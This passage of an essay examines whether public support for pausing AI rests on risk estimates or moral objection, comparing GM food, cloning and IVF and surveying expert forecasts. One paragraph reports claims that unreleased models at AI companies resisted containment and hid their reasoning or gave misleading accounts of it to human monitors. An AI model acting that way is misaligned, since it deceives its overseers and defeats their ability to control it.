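Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked about art, companions, chatbots and legal tools, and Friis and Riley asked about jobs. None of these researchers asked whether laboratories should stop building more powerful systems or what risk of catastrophe people would accept. A general moral attitude to AI, if there is one, might extend to those decisions, but this would need to be tested, since principled opposition to autonomous killing did not broadly extend to other military uses.

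Categorical opponents are also too few to account for most of the support for slowing AI down. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 64% of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. Even if everyone who called creating AI wrong regardless of its benefits also wanted a pause, they would make up about 41% of the pause's supporters. The two figures come from different surveys, but a gap this large would probably remain if the samples were better matched.

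People who want a pause in AI development may have no objection to the uses these studies covered. Someone might hang AI art on the wall, ask a chatbot about taxes and let software do their filing, and still want AI laboratories to stop. That person would score as a supporter of AI on every scale in these studies.

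## Whether caution about AI outruns the estimated risk

Someone who uses AI every day and still wants the laboratories to stop may simply believe that the next systems could kill her. Critics often say that opposition to GM food went far beyond the danger, and it is tempting to say the same about AI. Caution outruns the estimated risk when three conditions hold:

1. Informed people think the likely harm is low, and they broadly agree.
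2. Opposition is high anyway.
3. Opposition stays high when people learn what the informed people think.

Experts don't agree on how risky AI is, so there is no settled estimate that the public's caution could exceed. If people dropped their opposition once they learned the experts' estimates, they would merely have been misinformed about the risk.

Even caution that meets all three conditions can be reasonable. A shopper who sees no benefit in a new food has no reason to accept a tiny risk from it, and she may know what the experts think but not trust them. Caution greater than the estimated risk therefore suggests a non-consequentialist objection but doesn't prove one.

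### Four technologies compared

| | GM food | Human cloning | In vitro fertilisation (IVF) | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert view of the risk | Approved products are safe | Dangerous to the child | Uncertain at first, but the feared deformities did not appear | Estimates of catastrophe run from near zero to near certainty |
| Visible benefits | Few for shoppers in rich countries | None yet, since there are no cloned children | Children for infertile couples | Useful products now, with cures and wealth promised later |
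| Can people opt out? | Yes, if labels tell them what they are buying | Adults can, but a cloned child could not | Adults can | They can avoid the products but not a catastrophe |
| Can society reverse it? | Farmers can stop planting it, though engineered genes may spread | Doctors could stop, but any clones would live on | Doctors could stop | Perhaps not, if people lose control or die |
| What happened to opposition | It remains strong, especially in Europe | It has hardly changed since 2001 | It largely faded | The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year |

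GM food comes closest to meeting the definition. There is less evidence that opposition persists once people are informed than there is for the gap, but safety arguments changed the minds of fewer than one in five categorical opponents. Cloning doesn't meet the definition because experts also thought it was dangerous, and IVF no longer does because most people stopped objecting.

A good safety record is weaker evidence for AI than it was for IVF. Each healthy IVF birth was evidence that the next would be healthy too, since doctors were repeating much the same procedure. Each new AI model is different from the last, so years of safe chatbots are little evidence that a system that can outwit the people testing it would be safe.

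The comparison also treats AI as a single technology. Regulators have examined the GM maize that shoppers reject, but many people who want a halt to AI are thinking of systems that do not exist yet.

### What experts estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). The table gives the median expert's probability that, by each date, there will be a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

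| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

A catastrophe of this size would kill at least 800 million of the 8 billion people now alive. A 2% chance of it therefore means at least 16 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance means at least 80 million. Experts who gave such answers hardly agree that the expected harm is low.

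The difference between the scenarios matters for proposals to slow AI down. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society and policy less time to adapt. But the experts were comparing possible scenarios rather than policies. A pause might only postpone the rapid scenario, and then it would help only if people used the extra time well.

Other experts gave much higher figures for a broader range of harms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged that 18 of these had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no extra precautions. They put five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, at 10% or more even with cost-effective precautions.

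In that study, "catastrophe" included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so a very expensive cyberattack would count. The researchers note that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established risk-management frameworks. Someone who wants AI companies to stop at that level of risk is applying a standard that regulators already use elsewhere.

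Estimates by individual researchers vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures of 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Yann LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

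People who are well known for their views on AI risk are not a representative sample, and their estimates don't all refer to the same outcome. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures.

People disagree about the risk even when it is carefully defined. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

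Some experts may worry less about AI because they know little about the arguments for danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried. But people who already fear AI are more likely to study its safety, so their worry may explain their familiarity. Giving the experts material to read had no clear effect on their views.

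### Alarm inside the AI companies

Some people with the best access to the newest systems are also alarmed. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors.

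These employees know things that outside forecasters do not. The forecasters also answered in June, before an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, using an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model. Experts surveyed now might consider the rapid scenario more likely.

The report doesn't give the share of employees who are alarmed or the probability they assign to a catastrophe, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Some of the worried employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Anthropic told Axios that it may slow down or hold back even if that harms its own interests, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

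Critics could contrast a worried public with reassuring experts on GM food, but some of the experts who build AI are asking for restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development.

### What the public estimates

The public sometimes gives lower estimates of AI risk than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, respondents also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

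An earlier study, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 396 American voters and 118 AI experts in October 2023. By contrast, these voters generally thought that 18 possible harms were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and they gave higher probabilities to the existential ones in particular. They also preferred slower development. Since the surveys covered different harms and took place almost three years apart, they don't show that the public has become calmer.

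The public's exact estimates of AI risk deserve little trust. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal experiment, Americans put the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. They gave substantially lower answers when they chose from ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider. One group read a supposed argument for danger that was really about AI's contribution to music production, and found it more compelling than most of the real arguments.

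People who chose to attend a talk about the danger gave much higher estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

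Nobody can yet call the public's caution about AI excessive by the standard used for GM food, because the first condition is that experts agree the risk is low, and they don't agree on that for AI. The caution may still be unjustified. If the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is right and AI would otherwise have cured many diseases, a long halt could cause more deaths than it prevented. Someone who would refuse AI even after scientists had agreed it was safe would also be more cautious than the estimated risk warrants, whatever experts think now.

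### Using AI and wanting it stopped

In the Bryson Gillette poll, 46% of American adults said they used AI tools at least weekly. People who found AI deeply repellent would presumably avoid it, just as categorical opponents of GM food are less willing to eat it, so this level of use is evidence against a widespread aversion to AI itself.

Eriksson and colleagues found that the AI uses Americans had most experience of also tended to be those they found most acceptable, with correlations of about 0.7. Someone who lets AI tidy up her emails may still find a robot that raises children unacceptable. More experienced users were also more accepting of AI in general, but that correlation was only 0.22.

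People also don't choose all the AI they use. AI that handles customer service requests without human involvement was one of the five uses participants had the most experience with. Companies decide to install these systems, and a customer may use one only to get a refund.

Using an AI product, even willingly, is not consent to what the company builds next, because giving up the product would not remove the danger. Similarly, a driver can buy petrol every week and still vote for higher fuel taxes. If she gave up her car, she would lose a great deal and barely affect the climate, whereas a tax would change what everyone does.

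People's answers about policy fit this distinction. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents who encountered AI systems and AI news more often were slightly less supportive of slowing AI development, but no less supportive of banning advanced AI. The measure combines using AI with reading about it, so the result for users alone could differ.

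### From estimates to policy

If most people who want AI slowed resemble Ingrid, those who see more danger should support stricter policies. Bullock and colleagues found a strong link between the two. They measured perceived risk by asking people how far they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and might harm them, other Americans and future generations. They compared these answers with support for slowing AI development and for banning sentient AI, AI smarter than humans and the data centres needed to train it.

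People whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale) scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on support for bans, or nearly a full point. They scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing development, or about three-quarters of a point. Both estimates control for demographic differences and for trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 20–28% to 46%.

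These effects are large, but they don't show that most supporters of a ban are consequentialists. The model doesn't measure moral views, so if people who think AI is wrong also tend to call it dangerous, some of the influence of those views will appear as an effect of risk. The GM food data show that this could happen, since perceived risk predicted support for regulation even among categorical opponents.

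The survey also didn't measure how probable respondents thought extinction was. Ingrid, who puts the risk at 2%, would disagree that AI is "likely to cause human extinction" but still want a ban. Her answers would make her view on policy look less connected to her risk estimate than it is.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports another survey, on AI and national security, in which 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. Comparing the risk with one's own limit is how a consequentialist should approach the question. However, respondents who already disliked the race for leadership may have set their limit low enough to justify their view.

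Voters' choices between policies also suggest that many care more about safety than about stopping AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. Between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% the ban. Between a temporary ban and no rules, 63% chose the ban and 17% no rules.

Paul should prefer the ban to the standards, since standards would not address his objection. Some of the 21% are probably more like Ingrid and doubt that any standards would work, so the share who object to AI development in itself may be even smaller.

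Many people who support a ban in a poll that offers no alternative might prefer safety standards. Common Dreams reports one such poll, in which 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently, while 25% opposed it. The bill differs from the ban in the other poll, so we can't compare the numbers directly.

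### An experiment that could separate the motives

No study seems to have included people's estimates of catastrophe, their moral objections and their support for slowing or stopping AI development in one model. Eriksson and colleagues come closest, since they combine risk with unnaturalness and other moral qualities, but they studied how acceptable people find particular uses of AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues measured both risk estimates and preferences about the pace of development, but they compared voters with experts and did not test whether the more worried voters wanted slower progress.

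Attempts to change people's risk estimates have not settled the matter either. The arguments that AI Impacts tested raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 percentage points, and the researchers didn't ask about policy. The Harvard event moved the average by 6 points but had no comparison group. Its closest question to a policy question was whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and 93% already agreed before the talk.

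Frightening messages about AI can raise both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause. But they change how people feel as well as what they believe, so their effect can't show how much the risk estimate itself influences support.

A better experiment would first measure people's moral objections, including whether they think building advanced AI is wrong even if it is safe and useful. The questions would need the clarified wording that made most categorical opposition to GM food disappear. A week or two later, the researchers would give some participants the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% and others the worried experts' estimate of 20%. Both figures are real, and the researchers could explain the disagreement afterwards. Participants would then give their own estimate and say whether they wanted AI development to continue, slow down, pause or stop.

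A simple model of the answers would be

support for a halt = *a* + (*b* × risk) + (*c* × moral objection) + (*d* × risk × moral objection).

Here *b* measures how much support rises with the estimated risk among people with no moral objection, and *c* measures how much moral objection adds when the risk is zero. If people with moral objections respond less to risk, *d* will be negative. If everyone reasoned like Ingrid, *b* would be large and *c* close to zero. The two figures fall on either side of Ingrid's 1% limit, so her answer should depend on which one she accepts, while Paul's should not.

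The experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect a difference between 50% and 55% support, and more to find out whether people with moral objections respond differently. It would also fail if participants ignored the figures. In the AI Impacts experiment, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. That may be because participants did notice the figure it gave as an example of what experts believe, 5%, which was well below their own average.

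The researchers would also have to ask about other harms. According to the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people remained concerned about AI's present harms after reading apocalyptic warnings. Reassurance about extinction may not ease worries about jobs or misinformation either. Someone who accepts the 0.12% and still wants a halt may be protecting her livelihood, and the researchers would mistake her for Paul unless they asked.
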